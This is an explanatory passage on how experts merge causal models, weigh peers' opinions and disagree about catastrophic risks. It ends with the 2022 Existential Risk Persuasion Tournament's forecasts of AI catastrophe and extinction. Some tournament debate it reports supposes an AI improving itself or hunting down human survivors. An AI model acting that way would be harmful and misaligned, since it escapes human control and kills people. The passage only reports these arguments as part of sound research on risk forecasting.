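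Sometimes the models conflict only in part. Alrajeh and colleagues compare accounts of radicalisation in a Pennsylvania prison and in the Texas prison system. In the first account, the causes of disorder are corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to roam. In the second, they are rapid growth in inmate numbers, deprivation and the use of inmates to keep order. A looser merging rule keeps all six causes, but it leaves the outcome undefined for some combinations that neither expert described, such as lax management in a fast-growing prison. This gap is serious for questions about catastrophes, because a catastrophe may need several unusual conditions at once.

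The two prison experts may not disagree, since they may have studied different causes. In *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2018) therefore also record which causes each expert considered for each variable, including those the expert rejected. They illustrate this with a chemical reaction that needs enough of two reactants, A and B. The first expert studies the reaction and the second studies how B is produced.

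| | First expert | Second expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of B | the basic supply | the basic supply, plus 2 if freezing | the basic supply, plus 2 if freezing |
| Total of A and B needed for the reaction | 9 if freezing, 5 if cool, 4 if hot | 5 | 9 if freezing, 5 if cool, 4 if hot |

The second expert's diagram has no arrow from temperature to the reaction. Alrajeh's rule treats this as a claim that temperature has no direct effect, so the models conflict. But the second expert never considered the effect of temperature on the reaction. The first expert considered everything the second did, and can explain the second's results by supposing that the weather was cool, since the threshold is 5 in cool weather. The merged model therefore uses the first expert's equation for the reaction and, by the same reasoning, the second expert's equation for B. In the merged diagram,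 temperature has one arrow to B and another directly to the reaction.

Suppose it is freezing, the basic supply of B is 2, and someone sets the amount of A at 5. The first expert expects a total of 7, which is below the threshold of 9, and predicts no reaction. The second expects a total of 9 and predicts a reaction. The merged model also gives a total of 9, so the reaction occurs. If the amount of A is only 3, the merged total is 7 and no reaction occurs. The first expert predicts this correctly but the second does not, so each expert is wrong in one of the two cases.

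Two models can each be sensible but impossible to merge. One might have arrows from A to B and from C to D, and the other from B to C and from D to A, which together form a loop. Or one expert might think an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on, while the other thinks that a single lever always sets both switches alike and that the alarm can sound. In the merged model, the alarm could never sound because the switches would always match. Friedenberg and Halpern then call the models incompatible and conclude that the experts need more experiments.

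They also warn against explanations that are too flexible. An expert who explains a colleague's results by assuming that one neglected variable stayed constant has a stronger explanation than one that requires the variable to have taken exactly the right value each time.

### Translating hidden variables

Merging models assumes that experts who use the same word mean the same thing by it. This is hard to check when the word names a *latent variable*, which a person infers but does not observe. Suppose Alice and Bob watch two gauges, one on each bank of a stream, whose readings tend to rise and fall together. Alice attributes this to how wet the ground is. Bob has never thought about the ground and explains it with a hidden variable of his own.

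Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his happens to be. Anyone who knew the value of his variable could then work out the value of hers. They assume two things:

- Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of readings from the two gauges.
- Each person's hidden variable fully explains the connection between the gauges. To someone who knows its value, one gauge reveals nothing more about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*.

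Given these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if each gauge alone is enough to determine her variable. This condition is called *redundancy*, and a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a *natural latent*.

If each gauge alone determines how wet the ground is, that information is common to both gauges. Everything the gauges have in common goes through Bob's variable, so his variable must also determine how wet the ground is. To prove the converse, note that Bob could use the upstream reading as his hidden variable. Alice's guarantee covers that choice only if the upstream reading alone determines how wet the ground is. The same is true of the downstream reading, since Bob could have used that instead.

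Temperature comes close to meeting these conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring any sizeable portion gives almost the same temperature, and distant portions are nearly unrelated apart from that shared temperature. If two people both use natural latents for the same observations, each can translate the other's exactly into their own.

Redundancy is hard to satisfy. Suppose the ground is equally likely to be wet or dry, which is one bit of uncertainty, and each gauge independently misreads it one time in ten. A single reading leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the ground. The approximate version of the theorem then guarantees only that Bob's variable leaves no more than 0.94 of the original one bit. Longer records give a much tighter bound. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, then another thousand. The second batch leaves only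 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The coin's exact bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that people do share most concepts in practice. Babies, for example, learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. But the hidden causes of an unprecedented disaster may leave very few traces, unlike everyday objects, which leave many that anyone can observe.

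The assumption that the parties make the same predictions applies only to the two observations in question, so Alice and Bob can disagree about whether the levee will fail and still use the gauges to establish what "wet ground" means. Translation removes misunderstandings, but it doesn't settle how large the risk is, because Bob may understand Alice perfectly and still think that wet ground is harmless.

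### When people adopt the explanation that fits best

People with the same data, prior and vocabulary can still explain the data differently. *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2022) studies what happens when they exchange explanations. It assumes that each person adopts the explanation, among those they have heard, that makes the data most probable given their prior.

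The paper's main example concerns right-leaning voters before an election. They think each candidate is equally likely to win, but that a win for the left would probably be unfair, so they give a probability of 12.5% to a fair win for the left and 37.5% to an unfair one. The left-leaning candidate then wins fairly, and no official evidence of fraud appears. The voters agree on who won, but can interpret the lack of evidence in several ways. The middle row of this table adds a figure to one of the paper's cases.

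| Explanation | Chance of no evidence if the left won unfairly | Probability of the data | Resulting probability that the win was fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| fraud always leaves evidence | 0% | 12.5% | 100% |
| fraud escapes notice half the time | 50% | 31.25% | 40% |
| fraud never leaves evidence | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The last explanation fits best, so it spreads through the group. Voters who adopt it put the probability that the win was fair at 25%, the same as they would have said before the election if asked about a win for the left. An explanation that fits well makes the data unsurprising, and people have little reason to change their minds over unsurprising data. Exchanging explanations can therefore return beliefs to where they started and make everyone more confident that they understand what happened.

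The voters go wrong by picking one explanation after seeing the data. A Bayesian who had given the three explanations equal weight beforehand would average over them and reach 40%. The process can also separate two groups who had agreed. Before they talked, people in both groups who thought that fraud always leaves evidence were certain that the win was fair. If left-leaning voters have the opposite prior, the same explanation leaves them 75% sure that it was fair.

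Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that beliefs return all the way to the prior if everyone hears everyone else and the group can think of nearly every possible explanation. If people instead talk only to those who had a similar first reaction, each group settles on whichever of its initial beliefs was closest to the prior. Once a group has found explanations that fit well, a single outside argument is less likely to move its members than it would have been at the start.

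The evidence for this account is suggestive. Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite experiments in which people found better-fitting explanations more persuasive. They also cite polls from May 2020 to February 2021, a period when Covid-19 cases and deaths swung widely. Throughout, 82% to 85% of Democrats saw the virus as a significant health risk, compared with 41% to 46% of Republicans. Party loyalty or different news sources could also explain this stability.

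Sharing explanations can also correct a group's mistake. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) studies people who repeatedly average both their beliefs and their expectations of what they would see if each hypothesis were true. Its running example is a vaccination campaign. Suppose half the population is vaccinated but accounts for only 30% of severe cases, so the vaccine works. Three people with equal influence all expect vaccinated people to account for 50% of severe cases if the vaccine doesn't work. If it does, two of them expect 25% and the third expects 5%.

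If they share only their beliefs, all three eventually become certain that the vaccine doesn't work, because the third person treats the observed 30% as such strong evidence against it. If they also share their expectations, they settle on expecting about 15% if the vaccine works. The observed 30% fits 15% slightly better than 50%, so they reach the right conclusion. But if the third person had much more influence than the others, the group would still get it wrong.

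Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that sharing interpretations can't improve learning if everyone already reads the true hypothesis correctly, and can harm it if people see different data. In their model, people revise their expectations only by talking, never by checking them against observations. This isolates the effect of talk but removes the most obvious way to correct a misreading.

What people share about their theories may matter as much as whether they share them. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026) reports simulations in which the evidence shifts to favour the oxygen theory, but one group of agents receives only weak signs of this. That group becomes nearly certain of the oxygen theory when agents tell each other how much support each theory has accumulated, but does not do so within the simulated period when they keep this to themselves. These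 agents share a running score for each theory, which leaves less room for an explanation invented after the fact.

### Advice to trade models and look for cruxes

Some people who discuss catastrophic risks offer practical advice on how to share reasons. *A Sketch of Good Communication* describes a conversation between two people whose models give different probabilities. They talk until each understands how the other sees the world before combining their evidence and concepts to work out a new probability. The essay recommends spending an hour or two on the first step before either tries to change the other's mind, but it allows a team with an urgent practical decision to skip ahead.

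It also warns against adopting an expert's number without changing one's own model. Someone who does this stops noticing that the two conflict, and so loses a clue that something is missing. A reader adds in a comment that trading models can leave both people with more extreme beliefs than either started with, as it would with the engineer and the hydrologist.

The Center for Applied Rationality, an American nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, has taught a procedure called *double crux*. Each person looks for a crux, a question whose answer would change their view of the dispute. They then try to find a question that is a crux for both, and investigate that instead of the original question.

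Suppose Alice puts the chance that a dam will fail at 40% and Bob puts it at 4%. Alice is 75% sure that the wall is weak, and would put the chance of failure at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Bob thinks there is only a 5% chance that the wall is weak, and his corresponding estimates are 42% and 2%. An inspection that settled whether the wall is weak would cut the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 8, whatever it found. Looking for a shared question like this is much less useful if the disagreement is spread over many small questions, or if nobody can answer the shared question before the disaster happens.

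The evidence that either practice works is weaker than the case for trying it. *A Sketch of Good Communication* reports no test of its advice. The experiments on persuasion suggest that hearing a new model can change people's minds, but a model can be persuasive because it fits what they already believed. A direct test of double crux would have to measure how much of a real disagreement the shared questions explain, as a 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk tried to do.

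## How much weight to give the other side's opinion

Explaining a model of a risk can take hours, and the listener may still not understand it. Even then, the speaker's opinion can be evidence. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011) compares such an opinion to litmus paper. Litmus paper turning red is evidence of an acid because it is much more likely to turn red in an acid than in anything else. Similarly, a forecaster's prediction of rain is evidence of rain if she is much more likely to make it when rain is coming than when it isn't.

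### What an opinion is worth as evidence

Like any other evidence, an opinion multiplies the listener's odds on an event by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability that the speaker would express that opinion if the event were coming, divided by the probability that they would express it if the event were not coming. To estimate this ratio, the listener needs some idea of how the speaker's opinions vary with the facts, but doesn't have to understand the speaker's reasons.

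Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that a dam is unsafe, or odds of 1 to 9. One engineer calls 80% of unsafe dams unsafe, but only 10% of safe ones. Another calls most dams unsafe whether or not they are, including 95% of unsafe dams and 90% of safe ones.

| Engineer | Verdict | Likelihood ratio | Resident's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm tracks the danger | unsafe | 80/10 = 8 | 47% |
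| alarm tracks the danger | safe | 20/90 = 0.22 | 2.4% |
| alarmed either way | unsafe | 95/90 = 1.06 | 10.5% |
| alarmed either way | safe | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5.3% |

The engineer who is alarmed either way would probably have given the resident the same warning about a safe dam, so her warning gives him almost no reason to move, however sincere or well qualified she is. He would learn more if she told him the dam was safe. If another engineer warns about only 10% of unsafe dams and 1% of safe ones, his reassurance is weak evidence, but his warning multiplies the odds that the dam is unsafe by 10.

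Listeners seldom know these percentages, especially for a catastrophe that has never happened. But they can ask what would have led the speaker to the opposite conclusion. If an alarmed engineer cannot think of anything, she would probably have been alarmed whatever the evidence was.

A second opinion adds less if it depends on the first. If another engineer with the same record independently calls the dam unsafe, the resident's odds rise to 64 to 9, or 88%. If she is only repeating the verdict of the first engineer, who taught her, the probability stays at 47%. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most of their Harvard-trained contemporaries rejected it. Treating each philosopher's view as a separate opinion would count the views of a few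 teachers many times.

The listener may also know something that the speaker doesn't. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) imagines a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should use the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. But Elga thinks even this kind of complete deference is rarely reasonable, because nobody should defer to a forecaster who predicts that it will rain eggplants.

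### The case for moving towards an equal

Philosophers have focused on disagreements between *epistemic peers*. In Elga's sense, you count someone as a peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who often split restaurant bills in their heads. When their answers have differed, they have been right equally often. Tonight one is confident that each diner owes $43, and the other is just as confident that it is $45. Christensen argues that both should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Similarly, if their watches showed 4:10 and 4:20, neither would have reason to trust their own watch more just because they were wearing it.

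The *equal weight view* requires each party to judge who is more likely to be wrong without relying on the disputed reasoning. Otherwise, a diner who calculates that each person owes $43 could dismiss a companion's answer of $45 on the grounds that the answer is $43, and could dismiss 17 expert calculators who all got $45 for the same reason.

Elga's argument for the view concerns two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never see the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements he would expect to have been right in about 70. He would infer that he was the better judge merely by comparing his friend's answers with his own. Elga considers this absurd, so he concludes that the confidence should have been 50% each time.

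Giving two opinions equal weight doesn't always mean averaging them. Suppose half of all dams are unsafe, and two inspectors whose errors are independent each judge 80% of dams correctly. If they disagree about a dam, their likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel out, which leaves a 50% chance that it is unsafe. If both say "unsafe", the odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%, compared with 80% if only one inspector had judged it.

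Some people think that both parties may be reasonable and that neither needs to change its view. Christensen replies with an example of two doctors who have the same evidence about a patient. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 35% confident. It seems wrong for the first doctor to order the treatment while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's figure equally well. Kelly is more tolerant, at least of small differences, because he doubts that any body of evidence supports exactly one probability.

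The equal weight view also has a problem when the dispute is about how to respond to disagreement. Someone who holds the view and meets a respected philosopher who rejects it should apparently become less confident in it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) concludes that fully conciliatory views can give incoherent advice in such cases, and recommends giving ground on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. Christensen admitted in an interview with 3:16am that he was probably a bit more confident in conciliation than the view itself allowed.

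### The case for going back to the evidence

Kelly's main objection is that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose Alice and Bob read the same inspection reports on a dam, and she puts its chance of failing at 80% while he puts it at 20%. If they split the difference, they reach 50%, whether the reports describe a sound dam or one close to collapse. Kelly argues that if the reports support 20%, Alice should move further than Bob.

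Agreement can be just as misleading. Suppose the reports support 30%, but Alice and Bob misread them and say 70% and 90%. If they share their estimates and average them, they arrive at 80%. The equal weight view then seems to make 80% the reasonable answer, even though both misread the reports.

Kelly instead proposes the *total evidence view*, which says that Alice and Bob's beliefs should depend on both the reports and how each of them reacted to the reports. Sometimes the reports matter more, just as a friend's calculation that each diner owes $450 deserves almost no weight if the whole bill is less than that. In other cases the opinions matter more. For example, a mathematician who has found a valid proof should still lose some confidence if one colleague after another independently examines it and calls it unsound.

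When two peers disagree, Kelly expects the reasonable answer to lie between 50% and what the reports alone support. One of his reasons is that the two opposing opinions increase the share of the evidence that favours neither side. This is unconvincing, because two likelihood ratios that cancel out leave the odds unchanged. His better reason is that nobody can be certain they have read the reports correctly, and a peer's different reading is some evidence that they have made a mistake.

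The main difficulty for Kelly is that a person who has misread the evidence usually feels the same as someone who has read it well. Christensen imagines a doctor who has worked out a dose and then learns that someone earlier gave her a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such tasks. She must have the dose checked, even if she is in the 1% who are unaffected. Kelly accepts that people often cannot tell whether they have read the evidence well, but he denies that this makes those who misread it equally reasonable.

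The two philosophers are partly answering different questions. Kelly describes what the evidence supports, while Christensen describes what people should do when they can't tell whether they have read it correctly. Parties to a dispute about a catastrophe are in Christensen's situation, so his advice is easier for them to follow. But Kelly's objection gives them a good reason to reread the reports together before settling on a figure halfway between their own.

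### Disputes tangled up with other disputes

The diners know each other's records because they have checked earlier bills, and everyone could see the same result. Many disputes have no such independent test. Elga's example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions.

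Ann therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion even if she sets aside her own reasoning about it. She doesn't count Beth as a peer on this question, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own. Beth's disagreement may even make Ann more confident. If Ann thinks Beth answers only 30% of such yes-or-no questions correctly, a "no" from Beth multiplies Ann's odds on "yes" by 70/30, or about 2.3.

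A critic might say that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as one dispute, and so cannot use her own view of souls as a reason to trust Beth's judgement less. Elga replies that if Ann set the whole cluster aside, there would be no fact about what she thinks of Beth's judgement. We can ask what someone thinks of Jennifer Lopez setting aside what the tabloids say, but not setting aside the belief that the Earth exists, because too much else depends on that belief. Ann's ethics and politics depend on the cluster in much the same way.

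This explains why Ann and Beth don't treat each other as peers, but it gives either of them little justification for keeping her view. If Ann has no definite opinion of Beth's reliability once she sets the cluster aside, the equal weight view doesn't require her to suspend judgement, but it doesn't imply that she is probably right either. Beth can use the same argument, and they cannot both be right about abortion.

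Ann's low opinion of Beth also comes from counting their earlier disagreements as Beth's mistakes, which Elga says the friends at the races must not do. He can answer that those friends began as peers, whereas Ann and Beth may never have been. But suppose they had been peers when they first discussed souls. Each should then have moved towards the other, and neither would have built up such a long list of the other's errors. So whether they may now dismiss each other could depend on the order in which the questions came up, which has nothing to do with who is right.

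People who disagree about whether a dam will fail may also disagree about whether regulators act in time, whether old rainfall records still apply and how far to trust computer models. Specialists in a risk and superforecasters can each think their own skill is the one that matters. They could compare their track records on questions whose answers both sides accept, but they may then disagree about whether those records are relevant. Elga's argument is weaker for people who agree about most of the surrounding questions. He thinks they should move considerably toward each other's opinions, and that his view demands much more deference than most people show.

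### Whether persistent disagreement is honest

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, are harsher on people who hold to their opinions when others disagree. They start from Aumann's theorem but leave open which differences between priors are rational, and ask whether people meet the standards they apply to others. They call a disagreement "dishonest" if it arises mainly because people systematically break the standards of rationality they profess, which doesn't require anyone to be lying.

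Their argument runs as follows:

1. People are not born with opinions on everything they will later argue about, because human DNA has far too little room to encode them.
2. They may, however, be born inclined to believe that they reason better than others. Mood, wording and chance give people different first impressions of a topic, and this belief then stops them from giving other people's impressions equal weight.
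3. People criticise this kind of self-favouring belief in others, for example in a judge who stays on a case in which he has an interest.
4. They therefore break their own standard, and self-deception keeps them from noticing.

Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists surveyed expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

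Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare people who meet the standard must be. If one in 10,000 of two billion people met it, and everyone had a hundred long conversations with others chosen at random, about a thousand pairs should have recognised each other and stopped disagreeing dishonestly. They know of no such pairs, apart from relationships like those between cult leaders and followers. This is weak evidence, because they report no systematic search, and two people who had quietly stopped disagreeing would attract little attention.

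Critics of the paper can either reject its account of how people behave, or accept self-favouring priors as rational and stop criticising them in others. Few people would find the second option comfortable. Some disagreements also have innocent explanations. Christensen points out that people often know how carefully they have studied a question but not how carefully the other person has. On Kelly's view, someone who has read the evidence better can stay closer to their original opinion without claiming to be a better reasoner in general. Lederman showed that people can openly disagree despite a common prior if they don't know that they share it.

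The experiment in *Diverging Opinions* supports part of Cowen and Hanson's account. Its subjects were too sceptical of each other's decisions, even though they had no political or professional loyalties to defend in the task, so distrust of other people's reasoning may be enough to keep a disagreement going. But people who distrust others' reasoning are not necessarily biased in their own favour, since some people do reason badly. Also, only a sizable minority of the subjects kept disagreeing.

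Cowen and Hanson suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, strong emotion and unwillingness to consider contrary arguments. A person might then disagree only with people who show these signs more strongly. Cowen and Hanson concede that self-deceivers could emphasise whichever signs favoured them in each dispute. Two engineers could make that harder by agreeing on a list of signs before they discussed the dam.

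## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of nuclear, biological and AI catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds on an online platform. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy. At the end, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 was still about an eighth of the AI experts' estimate.

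### Who took part and how it worked

The organisers selected 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on nuclear weapons, 12 on biological risks, 9 on the climate and 15 who studied long-run risks in general. The other 89 participants were superforecasters, who had earned that name by predicting things like foreign elections and the price of gold over a year or two. A summary of the AI results by Hadshar and the Institute reverses the two totals, but it also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, more than its own total of 80.

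The economist Ezra Karger, who led the research, explained the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). It had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
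3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the members debated and revised again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members revised a last time.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023), the tournament had 59 questions. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophic risks, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term ones, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. Participants gave reasons for their numbers at every stage, and together wrote more than five million words.

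Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set money aside for bonuses under a *proper scoring rule*, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance expects a penalty of 0.16 if they say 20%, 0.17 if they say 10% and 0.25 if they say 50%.

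Bonuses like these are useless for questions about 2100. Few people care about $10 that will arrive in 78 years, and nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

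The organisers therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Besides giving their own forecasts, participants guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more the closer they came. They could not see those forecasts, so the best way to guess them was to think about what a well-informed group would conclude. Karger and co-authors had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, split equally into three groups to forecast short-term questions. The group paid for guessing superforecasters' answers did about as well as the group paid for accuracy, and both did better than the group with no incentive. But the published figures for 2100 are mainly participants' own beliefs, for which they were not directly paid.

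### What the two groups forecast

The questions defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Hadshar's summary gives these medians, or middle answers, for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
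| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one of the organisers reports that superforecasters' initial forecasts for AI-caused extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%. The zero may be the result of rounding, but no argument could have changed a forecast of exactly zero.

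The gap between superforecasters and specialists was smaller for some other dangers, as these forecasts for 2100 show:

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.5% |
| asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but thought AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. Superforecasters and experts gave almost the same figure for asteroids and other non-human causes, where the geological record gives some idea of how often disasters happen, so experts are not simply more alarmed about everything.

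### How far anyone moved

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the organisers' full report, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. The clearest change was in forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. Karger said in the interview that the experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The superforecasters moved slightly further from the experts' original position.

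The gap therefore shrank by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The ratio of the experts' odds to the superforecasters' odds fell less, from about 13 to 8. Part of the narrowing would have happened even if neither side had persuaded the other. The superforecasters' odds fell by about a quarter. If reassuring news had lowered everyone's odds by that much, the experts would have dropped to 4.6% and the gap to 4.2 points. Persuasion or drop-out might explain the experts' further fall to 3%.

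Karger put little weight on this convergence. It is statistically significant if every forecast is treated as independent, but forecasters had spent months on the same teams, so their forecasts were not independent.

Superforecasters' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive became less spread out, while AI experts' forecasts became more so. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation, a measure of spread, fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. On the question of when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among experts. A few extreme answers can greatly change a standard deviation, so the experts' figures may reflect only a handful of people.

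The quality of the arguments varied. Karger recalled experts who based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives personal estimates of existential risks. Superforecasters replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the discussion made no progress. On other questions, forecasters would revise their estimates when a teammate pointed out a fact they had overlooked. The debates about AI extinction were mostly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive within the forecast period and how it could kill everyone. Sceptics pointed to the millions of people who live in remote places, and others replied that an AI might improve itself until it found a way to kill them too.

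The groups agreed more about how to allocate resources. In surveys, both gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks. When asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in their final answers.

### Did people look for confirmation?

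Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They argue that this is puzzling if the participants were Bayesians methodically weighing evidence about the distant future, but less puzzling if people of limited rationality looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they faced little risk of soon being embarrassingly wrong. In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run.

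The lack of movement by itself does little to support this explanation. Bayesians who share a prior, trust each other and use the same variables should have come much closer together, but Sethi and Yildiz's model showed that Bayesians with different priors need not. Different priors would also explain why participants who gave high estimates of AI risk tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risk too, since they may have started with a general belief that the world is fragile. Karger notes that the risks themselves may also be linked, because AI could make biological attacks easier.

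Different priors are a weaker explanation for why new arguments had so little effect. Astral Codex Ten suggests that many participants had probably never encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction. A new argument should usually change someone's estimate, unless they think it is worthless or cannot fit it into their model.

The pattern of agreement would be better explained if the two groups considered the same variables when they forecast AI's capabilities but different ones when they forecast its consequences. Their forecasts of capabilities were fairly close. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI, which the question defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. Their dates for an AI having written three New York Times bestsellers were 2050 and 2038. But AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15%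 in some year before 2100, while superforecasters saw only a 2% to 3% chance. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as much. They seem to have expected AI to become highly capable without causing such large changes.

Agreement about AGI would not have closed the gap either. The same survey asked people to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

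*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, provides some further support for this account. Many respondents had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and those who knew the least about these concepts were also the least concerned. They may be unworried because they have never considered certain ways AI could go wrong. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the survey can't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first.

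Either account could also explain the two findings. If one forecaster expects AI capabilities to grow by 40% a year and another expects 50%, their predictions differ by only 15% after two years but by a factor of more than 200 by 2100. People with different expectations can therefore make similar short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones without seeking confirmation of their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the two groups scored about equally on the short-term questions that have since resolved.

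Whether the long-run forecasts were more extreme also depends on the scale. For AI extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02%, which is 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. The ratio fell to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. Measured by ratio, the groups therefore disagreed most about the nearest date, when embarrassment would come soonest. This doesn't refute the original claim, which was about the most worried individuals rather than the group medians. The difference between the 2030 medians is also so small in absolute terms that it would be unlikely to embarrass anyone.

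The asteroid forecasts are harder to reconcile with the idea that distant deadlines free people to believe what they like. The two groups agreed on them, even though nobody will score those forecasts before 2100 either. One could reply that few people have a stake in asteroids and that the historical record limits how far anyone's forecast can plausibly stray. But then the lack of feedback matters only where evidence is scarce, which is also where different priors and variables have the most influence.

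The tendency to overestimate other people's worry could come from a habit of using one's own view as a guide to theirs. Suppose everyone's guess at the group's median falls halfway between their own estimate and the true median, which is 3%. Someone at 20% will guess 11.5%, which is 8.5 points too high, while someone at 1% will guess 2%, which is only one point too low. The error is therefore much more noticeable in the more worried person. The habit can be rational, since a person who finds the evidence alarming has some reason to expect others who have seen it to be alarmed.

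The fifth of AI experts who best predicted other people's forecasts gave a median probability of 0.24% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. This is weak evidence for the lower figure, because the group had only five people and because anyone who judges others by themselves will guess better if their own views are close to typical. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

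Neither finding comes from observing how people look for evidence. A better test would ask participants to write down in advance how much a particular event or argument should change their odds. When it occurred, Bayesians with different priors would apply the ratios they had announced, while people seeking confirmation would find reasons to discount unwelcome evidence. To test for missing variables, the organisers could ask each side to list what its estimate depends on, explain the items that only one side had listed, and see whether estimates then moved sharply.

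Astral Codex Ten quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI. He met someone who found it mysterious how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, and the other person began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that this person had several similar doubts that never came up.

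### Objections to the tournament

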